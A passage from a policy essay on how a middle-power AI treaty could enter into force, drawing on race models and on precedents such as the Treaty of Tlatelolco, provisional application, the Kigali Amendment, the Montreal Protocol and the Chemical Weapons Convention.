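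In *The Detrimental Effect of Group Size on Institution Formation* (2025), Detemple and Kosfeld repeated the game with 308 students in groups of four, eight and twelve, keeping the profitability of an organisation constant. The success rate fell from 41 percent in groups of four to 15 percent in groups of eight and 11 percent in groups of twelve. About a fifth of the players always voted against an organisation that left a few people out. These players were no more common in larger groups, but every volunteer had to agree, so a larger group was more likely to include one who could block the organisation.

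That rule is stricter than a count condition, so the result is stronger evidence against lists of named states than against large treaties. But a looser voting rule may not raise contributions. *Public-Goods Games with Endogenous Institution-Formation* compared unanimity with plurality voting in an experiment. Plurality voting made a proposed organisation more likely to pass but made players less likely to propose one. The two effects cancelled out, and contributions hardly changed.

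Detemple and Kosfeld also offer some evidence on Carlson's question about whether refusing to start the test ban without a missing state puts pressure on that state. After a group had rejected an organisation because a few players stayed out, 45 percent of those outsiders volunteered in the next round in groups of four, but only 28 percent did in the larger groups, so most still stayed out.

Government ministries calculate more carefully than students playing for about 24 euros. But legislatures must approve treaties, and legislators can easily object that a rival is getting a free ride. The US Senate's opposition to a treaty like Kyoto may have reflected a sense of unfairness, fear of competition or both. A middle-power AI treaty would be more open to this objection than any of these games, because its two most conspicuous free riders would be the world's richest AI powers.

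### When one large state changes the others' choice

Tipping occurs when one state's entry makes joining the best choice for others that would otherwise stay out. It cannot happen among the ten equal states, because a state that restrains itself loses 3 no matter how many others do the same. For tipping to occur, that loss must shrink as more states join.

Competition can create such a cost. Suppose each small state's cost of 1 consists of 0.2 for running a licensing system and 0.4 for business lost to each large state whose companies need no licence. With both large states outside, each small state still gets −0.2 from a treaty of eight. If one large state joins, the cost falls to 0.6 and the small states' own restraint becomes worthwhile, giving each of them 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. They also gain from the large state's restraint, but they would gain from it whether they joined or not, so only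 the fall in cost changes their choice.

A single small state would still lose by acting alone, so the eight would also need a threshold. The entry of just one large state might not be enough either. If customers could easily move from a licensed Chinese company to an unlicensed American one, China's entry would save the middle powers much less than 0.4.

Real cases of tipping are hard to identify. The Paris Agreement took effect soon after China and the United States joined, but other governments may have been about to ratify anyway.

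### Restraint in a race

Models of an AI race drop the assumption that restraint benefits everyone. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states, one ahead of the other, that seek superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms humans at nearly all economically relevant work. Each state can race or pause. Racing improves a state's chance of getting there first, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15 percent chance that it loses control of the system, with ruinous results for both. A safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat is worth 0 if the winner takes everything, and a loss of control is worth −*C* to each state.

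Under the paper's formulas and its moderate setting for technological uncertainty, two evenly matched states both race if *C* is below about 0.8 and both pause if it is above about 2.2. In between, each prefers to do whatever the other does, so mutual racing and mutual pausing are both stable. Roussel and colleagues call this middle zone "Trust". Tipping is possible there because if one state can prove that it has paused, the other's best choice changes from racing to pausing.

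When one state leads, it may pause alone. Suppose the leader would win 80 percent of the time if both states raced or both paused. For values of *C* between about 0.3 and 1.8, the leader prefers to pause even if the other state races, and the other state does race. The leader's chance of winning then drops from 80 to about 65 percent, while the risk of catastrophe drops from 15 to about 5 percent.

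Suppose a middle power has a 5 percent chance of winning against a rival that is racing. If it pauses, its chance falls to about 2.4 percent and the risk of catastrophe falls from 15 to 14.6 percent. Restraint by a weak competitor does little to endanger it or protect anyone, which is consistent with the arithmetic of the eight small states.

The model is more favourable to a moratorium than its title suggests, because its "pause" does not stop development. When both states pause, one of them still wins, but does so safely, so neither gives up the prize. A treaty that did stop development would offer them less. The model also has only two players and a single decision, and it gives both governments the same estimate of *C*. Roussel and colleagues expect more states to make restraint harder to sustain. Some of the paper's co-authors are from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for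 a prohibition on superintelligence.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, ask when two blocs would keep an AI agreement that special hardware in their chips helps to verify. They set the value of continued cooperation at 1 and treat losing the race as no better than catastrophe, at 0. Cheating is then unattractive if

value of winning × chance of avoiding catastrophe × cheater's chance of winning < 1.

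If winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent, the agreement holds as long as a cheater's chance of winning is below 74 percent. If winning is worth 2, the limit drops to about 56 percent, so the agreement depends heavily on how much governments want to dominate. Fast detection keeps a cheater's chance of winning down because the other side can respond before the cheater has built up a lead.

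The same inequality applies to joining. Aarne and Petrie think a state with an 80 percent chance of winning might still join under plausible assumptions. Under their example values it would not, because 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08, slightly more than the 1 it would get from cooperating. It would join if it put the risk of catastrophe above about 17 percent, or if the other side offered concessions worth a little over 0.08. For a leader this close to indifference, a modest change in beliefs or terms could therefore matter more than the wording of the entry-into-force clause.

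### Where the climate models fail for AI

In the climate models, an outsider benefits from the members' restraint without harming them. An AI outsider may also take the members' customers or gain a military advantage. If each of the three outsiders in the seven-member treaty also reduced every member's payoff by 1, each member's gain would fall from 3 to 0. A participation threshold high enough for an emissions treaty could therefore be too low for an AI treaty to benefit its members.

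The benefits of an AI treaty may also not add up as they do for a climate treaty. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it is emitted, so a treaty that covers half the world's emissions has some value even if the other half continues. If the main danger from AI is one uncontrolled system, restraint by nine states may achieve very little while a tenth builds it. The additive model is still reasonable for everyday harms such as fraud or faulty medical software, which are also the harms a treaty without the superpowers can best address.

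Governments also disagree more about the benefits of an AI treaty than about those of a climate treaty. A climate model can assign every state a positive benefit from lower emissions, even if some benefit more. An administration that expects AI leadership to secure its country's future may regard its own restraint as a loss however many others join, and no participation threshold, whether a count or a percentage, can change that. AI training is also much harder to monitor than fuel use, which adds to the problem.

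The small number of decisive states is more encouraging. Barrett's pessimistic conclusions and the experiments with larger groups concern cooperation among many parties, but an agreement to restrain frontier AI could begin with just the United States and China. This helps those two states more than it helps the middle powers, which cannot make the agreement for them.

Most of these models also leave out any lasting loss from delay. The ten states get 0 until the threshold is met, but they can still collect the full benefit afterwards. An AI treaty could permanently lose part of its benefit while governments were still ratifying it. A high threshold may then bring in more members but delay the treaty until after some of the releases it was supposed to prevent.

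## Bringing part of a treaty into operation first

Negotiators can avoid some of this delay by letting willing states begin before the others, or by having the easier duties take effect first. They can allow each state to waive the conditions for entry into force, apply the text provisionally, set different conditions for different duties, or make a duty depend on how other states behave. Governments have tried all four, with mixed results.

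### Waivers and the Treaty of Tlatelolco

The Treaty of Tlatelolco, which opened for signature on 14 February 1967, bans nuclear weapons from Latin America and the Caribbean. Its negotiators nearly failed to agree on when it should take effect. The diplomat Jain (1966) recorded in *Note on the Third Session of the Preparatory Commission* that Mexico and Chile wanted it to take effect once eleven states had ratified it. Brazil, supported by Argentina, Colombia and Venezuela, wanted to wait until every state in the region had ratified it and all the nuclear powers had given guarantees.

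Mexico assumed the United States would defend it in any case. Brazil did not count on such protection, and it was unwilling to give up nuclear weapons while Cuba, which had accepted Soviet missiles in 1962, remained free to host them. Jain thought no compromise was possible unless one side changed its basic position. The largest countries would stay outside the zone if Mexico's terms were adopted, and the zone would exist only on paper under Brazil's.

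The final treaty contains both positions. Article 29 (Article 28 in the original numbering) sets four conditions, which appear in OPANAL's *Treaty of Tlatelolco* (2002), a text issued by the agency that the treaty created:

- Every eligible state in the region must ratify.
- Outside states with territories in the region must ratify a protocol that extends the ban to those territories.
- All nuclear powers must ratify a second protocol, in which they promise to respect the zone and not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against its members.
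- The states must conclude agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) on inspecting their nuclear activities.

The same article gives each signatory the right to waive these conditions "wholly or in part". If a state waives all of them, the treaty enters into force for that state on the day it deposits its declaration. The waiver can be very short. Costa Rica attached one to its ratification in August 1969, and the United Nations Treaty Series (1969) summarises it in a single sentence.

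The treaty therefore took effect one state at a time. The dates below come from Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database, under *Treaty for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in Latin America*.

| Date | Newly bound | Total bound |
|---|---|---|
| 20 September 1967 | Mexico | 1 |
| 22 April 1968 | El Salvador | 2 |
| 25 April 1969 | Barbados | 11 |
| 6 September 1972 | Colombia | 18 |
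| 18 January 1994 | Argentina and Chile | 27 |
| 30 May 1994 | Brazil | 28 |
| 23 October 2002 | Cuba | 33 |

FAS's *Treaty for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in Latin America* gives 25 April 1969 as the date of entry into force, although Mexico had by then been bound for nineteen months. Mexico's threshold of eleven states remained in the treaty only as the condition for setting up the agency.

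Both sides made predictions that proved wrong. Brazil's diplomats told Jain that Mexico would not find even eleven states, and named five countries that would stay out. Three of the five, Uruguay, Venezuela and Colombia, had joined by 1972. The Mexicans expected to win over Cuba within two or three years, but Cuba did not join until 2002. Full coverage took more than 35 years, and without the waiver the treaty could not have bound any state before then.

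The waiver also let governments look more committed than they were. Brazil was the second state to ratify, in January 1968, but the treaty did not bind it until it waived the conditions 26 years later, in 1994. Chile ratified in 1974 and also waited until 1994 to waive them. In *Common Security in Latin America* (1992), Mónica Serrano describes the article as a shield for Brazil, whose military government wanted to keep its nuclear options open. According to the US State Department's *Editorial Note*, the Carter administration sought help from Mexico and other governments to bring the treaty into full force within two years. Brazil was still suspicious of Argentina's and Chile's nuclear ambitions and of France's reluctance to sign.

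OPANAL's *Memorandum from the General Secretariat* (1995) credits amendments to the treaty with bringing in Argentina, Chile and Brazil. In 1992 the members gave the IAEA sole authority to carry out special inspections and barred anyone from passing a state's reports to outsiders without that state's consent. The amendments probably removed a final obstacle, but they don't explain the change of policy, because Argentina and Brazil had already given up their claim to carry out "peaceful" nuclear explosions and accepted international inspection of their nuclear programmes.

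Staying out had some disadvantages. During the Falklands War of 1982, Argentina suspected Britain of bringing nuclear weapons into the South Atlantic. But as Serrano explains, Argentina could not call a special meeting of the agency's members because it had never ratified the treaty.

The nuclear powers also joined at their own pace. Britain and the United States were the first to ratify the second protocol, followed by China in 1974 and the Soviet Union in 1979. The protocol was the first nuclear arms control agreement that China joined, even though Latin American governments had written it. It required China to respect the region's nuclear-free status, but China did not have to give up any weapons.

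The Geneva negotiators could name the United States and China in the entry-into-force clause and let each state waive that condition. Canada could waive it and start licensing, while Japan could ratify without a waiver and wait. But each waiver would take effect separately, so a state could be bound alone. Mexico lost little by being bound alone for seven months, because it had no plans to build a bomb. Canada would be restricting its own companies, and in the model of eight small states, one that acted alone lost more than it gained. The drafters could avoid this by having waivers take effect together once twenty states had made them. They could also prevent another wait like Brazil's, which lasted 26 years, by having ratifications without a waiver lapse after five years.

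Tlatelolco's exit terms might also reassure a nervous government. A member that leaves the treaty must wait three months, but a member that withdraws its waiver is released on the day it delivers the notice, though it must still cite circumstances that affect its supreme interests, or peace and security. A similar exit would make an AI treaty easier to join early, but also easier to abandon under pressure from Washington.

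### Provisional application

Under Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, states can apply all or part of a treaty before it enters into force, if the treaty provides for this or the negotiating states agree to it in some other way. The Convention gives little more detail, but the International Law Commission's non-binding *Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties* (2021) does. The Commission is a UN body of lawyers that helps to codify international law.

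States can agree to provisional application in the treaty itself, in a separate treaty or by a conference resolution. A single state can also declare that it will apply a treaty provisionally, but the others must expressly accept. The guide's example is Syria's 2013 declaration that it would apply the Chemical Weapons Convention at once, although that treaty has no provision for this. The example fits the rule badly because the other parties did not object but did not expressly accept either.

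Unless the states agree otherwise, provisional application creates binding obligations, and a state that breaks them is responsible for the breach. It cannot use its own laws as an excuse, unless the agreement made provisional application subject to those laws. But a state can normally leave just by notifying the others that it does not intend to become a party, and the guide sets no general notice period. Rights and obligations that have already arisen remain after it leaves.

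The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) applied provisionally for 47 years. The 23 governments that completed it in October 1947 set a weighted condition for full entry into force, which was acceptance by governments with 85 percent of the group's external trade. They never met it. Eight of them, including the United States, Britain and France, signed a separate protocol to apply the agreement provisionally from 1 January 1948. Provisional application also had a named-state condition, because all eight had to sign by 15 November 1947. Other governments joined later, and the GATT governed most of world trade until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995.

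The protocol made this easy because it required little of national parliaments. Governments had to follow the GATT's rules on matters such as quotas and subsidies only as far as their existing laws allowed. The United States could therefore keep a law that put extra duties on subsidised imports without proof that they harmed American producers, although the GATT required such proof. President Truman could also bring the country in without a vote in Congress, because he already had authority to negotiate tariff cuts. A government could leave on 60 days' notice.

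The GATT is a poor guide to starting without a superpower, because the United States was one of the eight. A better example is Protocol No. 14 to the European Convention on Human Rights, which simplified procedures at the overloaded court in Strasbourg. It needed ratification by all 47 members of the Council of Europe, and by 2006 only Russia was missing. In May 2009 the members agreed in Madrid that any state could provisionally accept the main changes for cases brought against it. The International Law Commission lists ten states that made declarations accepting them, including Germany, Britain and Spain. Russia ratified in February 2010. It is unclear whether being bypassed led Russia to ratify, but the other states no longer had to wait for it.

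The legal risk became clear in the dispute over Yukos, a Russian oil company. In 1994 Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors, but never ratified it. The treaty required signatories to apply it provisionally as far as this was consistent with their constitutions, laws and regulations. They could opt out by declaration, but Russia did not. After the Russian authorities broke up Yukos through tax claims and forced sales, its majority shareholders took Russia to arbitration. In 2014 the arbitrators awarded them more than $50 billion.

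The case depended on what the reference to national law meant. Russia argued that its law did not allow arbitrators to decide such a dispute, so it had never been bound by the treaty's arbitration clause. The arbitrators decided that the limit concerned the treaty as a whole, not individual articles. Because Russian law permitted provisional application in general, the whole treaty applied. In 2016 a Dutch court preferred Russia's article-by-article reading and set the awards aside. An appeal court reinstated them in 2020, and the Dutch Supreme Court rejected Russia's last challenge in October 2025. Russia had announced in 2009 that it would not become a party, but the treaty protected existing investments for another twenty years.

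The Commission's guide does not settle which reading was right. It allows states to limit provisional application by reference to their own laws, as long as the limits are "sufficiently clear". The Energy Charter Treaty's clause was unclear enough that judges and arbitrators disagreed about it for more than a decade.

An AI treaty would be unlikely to let investors sue governments, so a bill of this size is improbable. But government lawyers will remember the case, and some may advise against any open-ended commitment. The Geneva treaty could reduce the risk by listing the articles that apply provisionally and leaving out any that allow claims before a court or tribunal. Canada might apply the articles on incident reporting as soon as it signed, under its ministers' existing powers, and wait for Parliament before licensing anything. The guide warns that provisional application is not a way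 around domestic procedures. When the UN General Assembly welcomed the guide in December 2021, it also stressed that provisional application is voluntary, so the United States and China could not complain that anyone had imposed it on them.

Drafters can also have a preparatory body start work before a treaty enters into force, as they did for the test ban. The campaign group METO has drafted a treaty to rid the Middle East of weapons of mass destruction. It would enter into force after 13 of 24 states had ratified, and a preparatory commission would carry out the monitoring until then. The draft therefore does not depend on Israel, the only state in the region that other governments believe has nuclear weapons. But monitors could enter Israeli sites only if Israel agreed.

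### The Kigali Amendment's two conditions

A treaty can also require few ratifications for most of its duties to take effect and more for those that need more participants. The Kigali Amendment of October 2016 added hydrofluorocarbons, powerful greenhouse gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners, to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. Most of the amendment was to take effect on 1 January 2019 if 20 parties had ratified it by then. Its restrictions on trade with non-parties start on 1 January 2033 and require 70 ratifications. If either total had been reached late, the rules that depended on it would have started 90 days after the last ratification needed.

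Sweden provided the twentieth ratification in November 2017, so the amendment took effect on the earliest possible date. The number of ratifications passed 70 during 2019, so the only remaining condition for the trade restrictions is their start date. China joined in 2021 and the United States in 2022.

Each of the two numbers suits the duty it applies to. Twenty countries can usefully reduce their own use of a gas, since every tonne they avoid helps the climate. If the same twenty had cut off trade with everyone else, they might have hurt themselves more than the outsiders. The long delay also gave outsiders more than sixteen years' warning. The main duty also starts at different times for different countries. Most rich countries had to begin cutting in 2019, while most developing countries had to freeze their consumption in 2024 and a smaller group, including India, has until 2028.

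Because each government ratified the whole package at once, no parliament will have to vote again when the trade restrictions start. This is a large advantage over negotiating the harder duties later in a separate protocol, which could take years to agree and then need its own ratifications.

Any 70 parties could meet the Kigali Amendment's higher threshold, so no single country could block it. An AI treaty could use a similar threshold for duties that become worthwhile as more countries join, such as common rules for testing medical software. The threshold would not work for limits on frontier training, because 70 countries with hardly any advanced chips would achieve no more than 20 such countries.

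### Duties that depend on what others do

Some treaties bind a state only while other states behave in a certain way. The Hague Convention of 1907 on land warfare, for example, applied only if every state fighting in a war was a party. Serbia had not ratified it, so the convention did not formally apply when Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia in July 1914. Because Serbia was in the war, the convention also did not formally apply later between Germany, France and Britain, although all three were parties.

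The 1929 Geneva Convention on prisoners of war stayed in force between its parties even if another state in the war had not joined. The 1949 Geneva Conventions also require parties to apply the rules towards a state that has not joined, if that state accepts and follows them.

The obligations in the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, applied country by country. Britain, France, the Soviet Union and many others joined with reservations under which they were bound only towards other parties, and would no longer be bound towards an enemy if it or its allies used the banned weapons first. The protocol therefore became a promise not to use these weapons first. A violation by one enemy did not release a state from its duty towards everyone else.

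Country-by-country duties work for poison gas because an army can use it against one enemy and not another. An AI developer cannot train a model to be more capable only in relation to China. Such duties therefore suit AI only where a state can treat other states differently, for example by sharing test results with states that share theirs or by promising particular states not to use AI to attack their power grids.

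The London Naval Treaty of 1930 used a more gradual method. Its limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines bound the United States, Britain and Japan, but not France and Italy, which signed the treaty but refused those limits. Under Article 21, a party could exceed its own limits if it believed that new construction by a country not bound by them had materially affected its security. It had to tell the other two by how much and why, and they could then make proportionate increases. In 1936 Britain invoked the clause to keep old destroyers that it would otherwise have had to scrap.

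The clause kept a French or Italian building programme from destroying the whole treaty. Its weakness was that each party judged for itself whether it needed more ships, and one party's decision could raise everyone's limits.

Tlatelolco has a similar clause on new nuclear powers. If such a power emerges once the treaty is in force throughout the region, members that have not waived the condition about nuclear powers can suspend the treaty until that power ratifies the second protocol. Serrano notes that no party asked for a suspension when India tested a nuclear device in 1974. India denied that the device was a weapon.

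Suppose the Geneva treaty capped the computing power of a single training run and let parties raise the cap when an outside developer exceeded it. A company can train a model in months and reveal it only on release, whereas warships took years to build in shipyards that foreign diplomats could watch. The cap would keep rising to match the largest American training runs and would soon restrict nobody. Letting parties train equally powerful models would also not make the outsider's model less dangerous.

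An escalator clause makes more sense for rules whose main cost is lost business. For example, the parties could require 90 days of testing before a model's release, and let a government shorten the period to 45 days if an unlicensed competitor had released a similar product. The treaty would then provide less protection, but it would not collapse.

### Sorting the duties in an AI treaty

To decide which duties can start early, negotiators need to ask what a small group would gain from each duty if the United States and China did nothing, and what the duty would cost the group's own companies. The starting points in this table are illustrative.

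| Duty | Gain without the superpowers | Possible start |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Early warnings about models in use at home | Provisionally, on signature |
| Secretariat | Staff, records and regular meetings | Ten ratifications |
| Shared evaluation | Pooled experts and lower costs | Ten ratifications |
| Licensing of training runs | Some protection at home, but training may move abroad | Thirty ratifications |
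| Limits on frontier training | Very little | After both superpowers accept similar limits |

Incident reporting is the easiest part to start first, because Canada can warn Japan about an American model without the US government's permission. Even two countries gain from exchanging reports, and each new member adds more. The cost to domestic companies is small, especially if foreign suppliers must report on the same terms.

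Shared evaluation would let several countries employ one strong team of testers. The team could study any released model, including Chinese models whose weights anyone can download, but would need the company's permission to test an unreleased American model. A secretariat can also start small, though with only three members it would risk the problem Magliveras identified in the Shanghai agreement. A minimum of ten would make it less dependent on one or two governments and would still be quick to reach.

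It is harder to decide when licensing should start, because it has benefits at home but imposes costs that competitors outside the treaty avoid. A threshold of thirty members would at least assure each member that it was not acting alone, and an escalator clause could limit the damage to its companies.

Limits on frontier training should be a staged duty, an obligation in a treaty already in force that starts only when a further condition is met. Canada, for example, would ratify the whole treaty and report incidents at once, but restrict frontier training only after the United States and China had accepted similar restrictions. Naming the two countries in this condition does much less harm than naming them in the clause on entry into force, because the US Senate could hold up only the training limits, not the reporting, evaluations or licences. Naming them is also simpler than setting a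 share of computing power that can't be reached without both countries, because estimates of China's share differ.

The condition need not require either country to join the treaty. The two might prefer to restrain each other through a bilateral deal, and the drafters could let such a deal start the middle powers' duty. The 1949 Geneva Conventions similarly cover a country that has not joined them but accepts and applies their rules. Someone would have to decide whether the American and Chinese limits were strict enough. A two-thirds vote of the parties would be safer than letting each party decide for itself, as under the London treaty, because a reluctant government could then find a reason to wait.

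### The objection to staged duties

Critics can fairly object that staging postpones the most important measures. If the worst danger comes from the most capable models, a treaty that starts with incident reports does not address that danger. It may even make matters worse, since ministers can claim to have acted and voters may stop asking for more. Experience with nuclear treaties gives some support to this fear. The parties to the nuclear weapons ban have repeatedly put off their trust fund. The nuclear powers promised in 1968 to negotiate disarmament in good faith, and several are now modernising their arsenals.

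The reply is that the middle powers cannot make those limits take effect sooner by accepting them without the United States and China. Canada and Japan would give up training advanced models and get almost no safety in return, as the racing model of Roussel and colleagues suggested. Many governments would refuse to ratify on those terms, and the treaty might then lose its reporting and evaluation provisions as well.

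A staged duty is also firmer than a promise to negotiate, because the parliaments have already approved it and it starts automatically when the condition is met. That could matter to the United States and China, because if they ever agreed to limit training, each would worry that its companies might move the work to Canada or Japan. Thirty countries with a staged duty would already have promised to prevent this. Their promise alone is unlikely to persuade either superpower to stop, but it would remove one reason for continuing.

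The reply is convincing for limits on frontier training but much less so for licensing, which has domestic benefits. Negotiators under pressure from their own AI companies will be tempted to delay licensing too, and perhaps evaluation. If all three were delayed, the treaty would initially require little more than reporting.

A dormant duty can also become outdated. A limit on computing power written in 2027 might be meaningless by 2035, when developers may need far fewer operations to train an equally capable model. The treaty could leave the figure to an annex that the parties revise every year, even while the duty is dormant. It could also let any state waive the condition for itself, as Tlatelolco does. And if the superpowers had accepted nothing after five years, the treaty could require the parties to vote on whether to start the limits without them, so that the wait would not continue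 by default.

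## Rules that give outside states a reason to join

A treaty obligation that takes effect only once the United States and China join puts no pressure on them to do so. The parties can add pressure through non-party rules, which govern how they treat states outside the treaty. They can refuse to sell certain goods to those states, stop buying from them, or reserve some benefits for parties.

A government deciding whether to join a treaty weighs what it would lose by complying against what it would lose by staying out. A non-party rule works when staying out would mean the greater loss and when members would enforce the rule, which depends on how much enforcing it would hurt them. The rules of the Montreal Protocol and the Chemical Weapons Convention met both conditions for at least some outside states.

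### The Montreal Protocol's trade ban

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once cooled most refrigerators and propelled most aerosol sprays. They destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required rich countries to freeze their use of CFCs and then halve it by the end of the century. It also covered halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers.

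The Montreal Protocol could take effect on 1 January 1989 if at least eleven states had ratified it and they accounted for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the controlled substances. The United States and the European Community together accounted for more than half of that consumption, so the treaty could not take effect without at least one of them. It took effect on that date with 29 states and the Community as members, covering about 82 percent of world consumption, so states that stayed out faced a group that made up most of the market from the start.

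UNEP's *Article 4* sets out what the parties must do about trade with everyone else. These are the rules for the CFCs and halons in the original treaty:

| Trade with non-parties | Rule |
|---|---|
| Imports of the chemicals | Ban from 1 January 1990 |
| Exports of the chemicals | Ban from 1 January 1993 |
| Imports of products that contain them | List of products by 1 January 1992, ban within a year of the list taking effect |
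| Imports of products made with them but not containing them | Decision by 1 January 1994 on whether a ban is feasible |

The Montreal Protocol's list of restricted products included refrigerators, car air conditioners, aerosols and portable fire extinguishers. In 1993 the parties decided that it was not feasible to ban products made with CFCs but not containing them. A customs officer cannot tell whether a circuit board was cleaned with CFCs, because they leave no useful trace.

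Two further paragraphs made the article fairer and harder to evade. One lets the parties exempt an outside state from the trade bans if they find that it fully complies with the protocol's limits and it has submitted data to show this. The bans therefore penalize uncontrolled use of the chemicals, and a state can escape them without joining. The other paragraph treats a state as a non-party for any chemical whose limits it has not accepted, so a state that had ratified only the 1987 text faced trade bans on the chemicals added by later amendments.

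### Why China and India joined

Developing countries used few CFCs in 1987 but expected to use many more. The Montreal Protocol gave those that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms per person ten years before its limits applied. Producers in rich countries could also exceed their own limits slightly to supply them. A developing country that imported its CFCs could therefore use more of them if it joined, because members would stop selling to non-members.

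The offer was weaker for China and India, because both made CFCs at home. Together they had over a third of the world's people, and if each household had eventually bought a refrigerator that used CFCs, the rich countries' cuts would have achieved much less. At a London conference in March 1989, both governments argued that the rich countries had caused the damage and should pay for the remedy. They wanted a fund and access to the technology for making substitutes.

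In June 1990 the parties met in London and agreed to create the fund. It would have $160 million for its first three years, and up to $240 million if more countries joined, which everyone understood to mean China and India. The United States had opposed new money but dropped its objection shortly before the meeting. The parties also accepted that developing countries' ability to comply would depend on whether they received the money and technology. The Chinese and Indian delegations then said they would recommend joining. China acceded on 14 June 1991 and India on 19 June 1992.

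The fund was already operating by then, because the parties had started it on an interim basis in January 1991. The United Nations' *Handbook Montreal Protocol Ozone* records that the London amendment, which gave the fund a permanent legal basis, did not enter into force until 10 August 1992.

The order of events suggests that the money mattered more than the trade ban. China and India had known about the ban since 1987 but had still not joined when the first part of it took effect in January 1990. They joined once the fund existed, which addressed their public complaint. The trade rules may have helped, since China hoped to export appliances and the ban on products was approaching. They probably mattered more to South Korea, which sold cars and electronics to the members. It joined in February 1992 and did not draw on the fund.

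### A treaty that would start without Washington

The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention bans the production, possession and use of chemical weapons and provides for inspections to check compliance. It could take effect 180 days after any 65 states had ratified it, but not before January 1995. The United States and Russia, which had the largest stockpiles, had both signed, but the treaty could take effect without either of them ratifying it.

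President Bush's administration signed the convention in January 1993, and it then sat in the Senate for more than three years. Senators had agreed to vote by 14 September 1996. Shortly before that date, the Republican presidential candidate, Bob Dole, announced his opposition to the convention, and the Clinton administration withdrew it to avoid defeat. On 31 October, Hungary became the 65th state to ratify, which meant the convention would enter into force on 29 April 1997 whatever the Senate did.

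If the United States was still outside the convention on that day, it would have no seat on the 41-member Executive Council to be elected at the first conference of the parties, which was to open in The Hague on 6 May. Americans could not serve as inspectors, because the convention reserves its staff posts for citizens of the parties. American chemical companies would also face restrictions on their trade.

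The convention sorts chemicals into three schedules according to their danger and their ordinary uses. Parties may not trade chemicals on the first schedule, which includes nerve agents, with states outside the convention. Three years after entry into force, the ban extends to the second schedule, which includes thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both mustard gas and some inks. Exports of chemicals on the third schedule to outside states require a certificate promising peaceful use. Issues in Science and Technology's *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban* dates the start of the "automatic economic penalties" to May 2000, so the most costly restriction was still three years away when the Senate voted.

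In the debate on 23 April, Senator John Kerry of Massachusetts said that rejecting the treaty would cost the industry a significant part of its $60 billion in exports, which he estimated at $600 million a year, or 1 percent (Congressional Record, 1997). An opponent put the direct cost of complying at more than $200 million a year. Both figures came from advocates, but together they put the cost of exclusion at about three times the cost of membership. The president's national security adviser, Samuel Berger, made a similar case in a newspaper article that the Congressional Record reprinted that day. He wrote that the treaty would start "with or without us" and that the United States would lose the ability to enforce rules it had helped to make.

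On 24 April the Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26. The United States deposited its ratification the next day, four days before the treaty entered into force. The Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2003) counts it as the 75th state to ratify. China also deposited its ratification on 25 April, and Russia followed in November.

### What moved the Senate

*The Battle to Obtain U.S. Ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) is the fullest account of the vote, written by Krepon, Smithson and Parachini, who had worked to win it. Krepon thinks the White House concentrated on the treaty only because it faced a deadline that nobody could change. This is convincing, because the administration had done little for the treaty in four years and began a serious campaign only after Hungary ratified.

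The deadline gave opponents leverage too. Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, would not release the treaty until the administration agreed to merge three independent agencies into the State Department. The Senate attached 28 conditions to its approval. One bars inspectors from taking chemical samples out of the United States, and Krepon and colleagues feared that China, Russia and Iran would copy it.

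The date explains why the Senate voted in April 1997, but not why 74 senators voted yes when only 56 votes were secure two days earlier. Military security was probably their strongest reason. Congress had already decided in 1985 to destroy the American stockpile, so by joining, the United States gave up no weapon it meant to keep, while other states would have to destroy theirs. Many retired commanders endorsed the treaty for this reason.

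The trade restrictions mattered mainly because they gave chemical companies, which would normally oppose a treaty that sends inspectors into their factories, a reason to lobby for it. The chemical manufacturers' association campaigned for ratification, and its members told senators that automatic sanctions would damage their exports. Krepon and colleagues report that undecided Republicans paid particular attention to the industry and the military. The companies also supported the treaty because they had helped design its inspections and disliked any association with poison gas.

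There is much less evidence that the council seat or the inspectors' posts changed any votes. Supporters could cite them to colleagues who wanted to wait, because a country that joined late would miss the first decisions about how inspections worked. Trent Lott, the Republican leader in the Senate, gave a different reason for his support, which was President Clinton's written promise to consider withdrawing if other states abused the treaty's provisions on sharing technology. Even with that promise, Lott said only that the country was "marginally better off" inside the treaty.

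The treaty's starting date followed from its text and Hungary's ratification, and a delay of even a few weeks would have meant that the United States missed the first election to the council. Opponents doubted that the deadline was real, and *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (Spring 1997), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, called it "artificial". This was partly right, since the United States could have ratified in June and become a party thirty days later.

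The Senate also rejected two proposals to make American membership depend on other countries. One, which would have required Russia to ratify first, failed 66 to 34. The other, which named China, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Syria, failed 71 to 29. Either would have let foreign governments block American ratification, much as each of the 44 states on the test ban treaty's list can keep that treaty from taking effect for the others.

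The Senate rejected the test ban only two and a half years after it approved the chemical treaty. The test ban could not start without the United States, so it set no deadline, and a vote against it cost American companies nothing. Richard Lugar and John McCain, the Republicans who did most to get the chemical treaty through, both voted against the test ban. The different clauses only partly explain the different results, because the United States had already given up on chemical weapons but still relied on nuclear ones.

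### What an AI treaty could withhold

The MIRI Technical Governance Team, a research group that wants a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence, has proposed rules for how members of an AI agreement would treat states that stay out. Members would deny those states advanced chips and the machines that make them, and would ban AI services developed there. States that joined would get time on the members' supervised computing clusters. Under the plan, the United States and China would join early, and much of the plan's strength depends on that. If both stay out, the middle powers have fewer means of pressure, and some of those would be dangerous to use.

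The middle powers control access to their own markets, and the richer ones are large markets for American AI companies. But banks, hospitals and ministries in those countries already depend on American models, and few governments would cut off those institutions' access in a single day to punish the United States.

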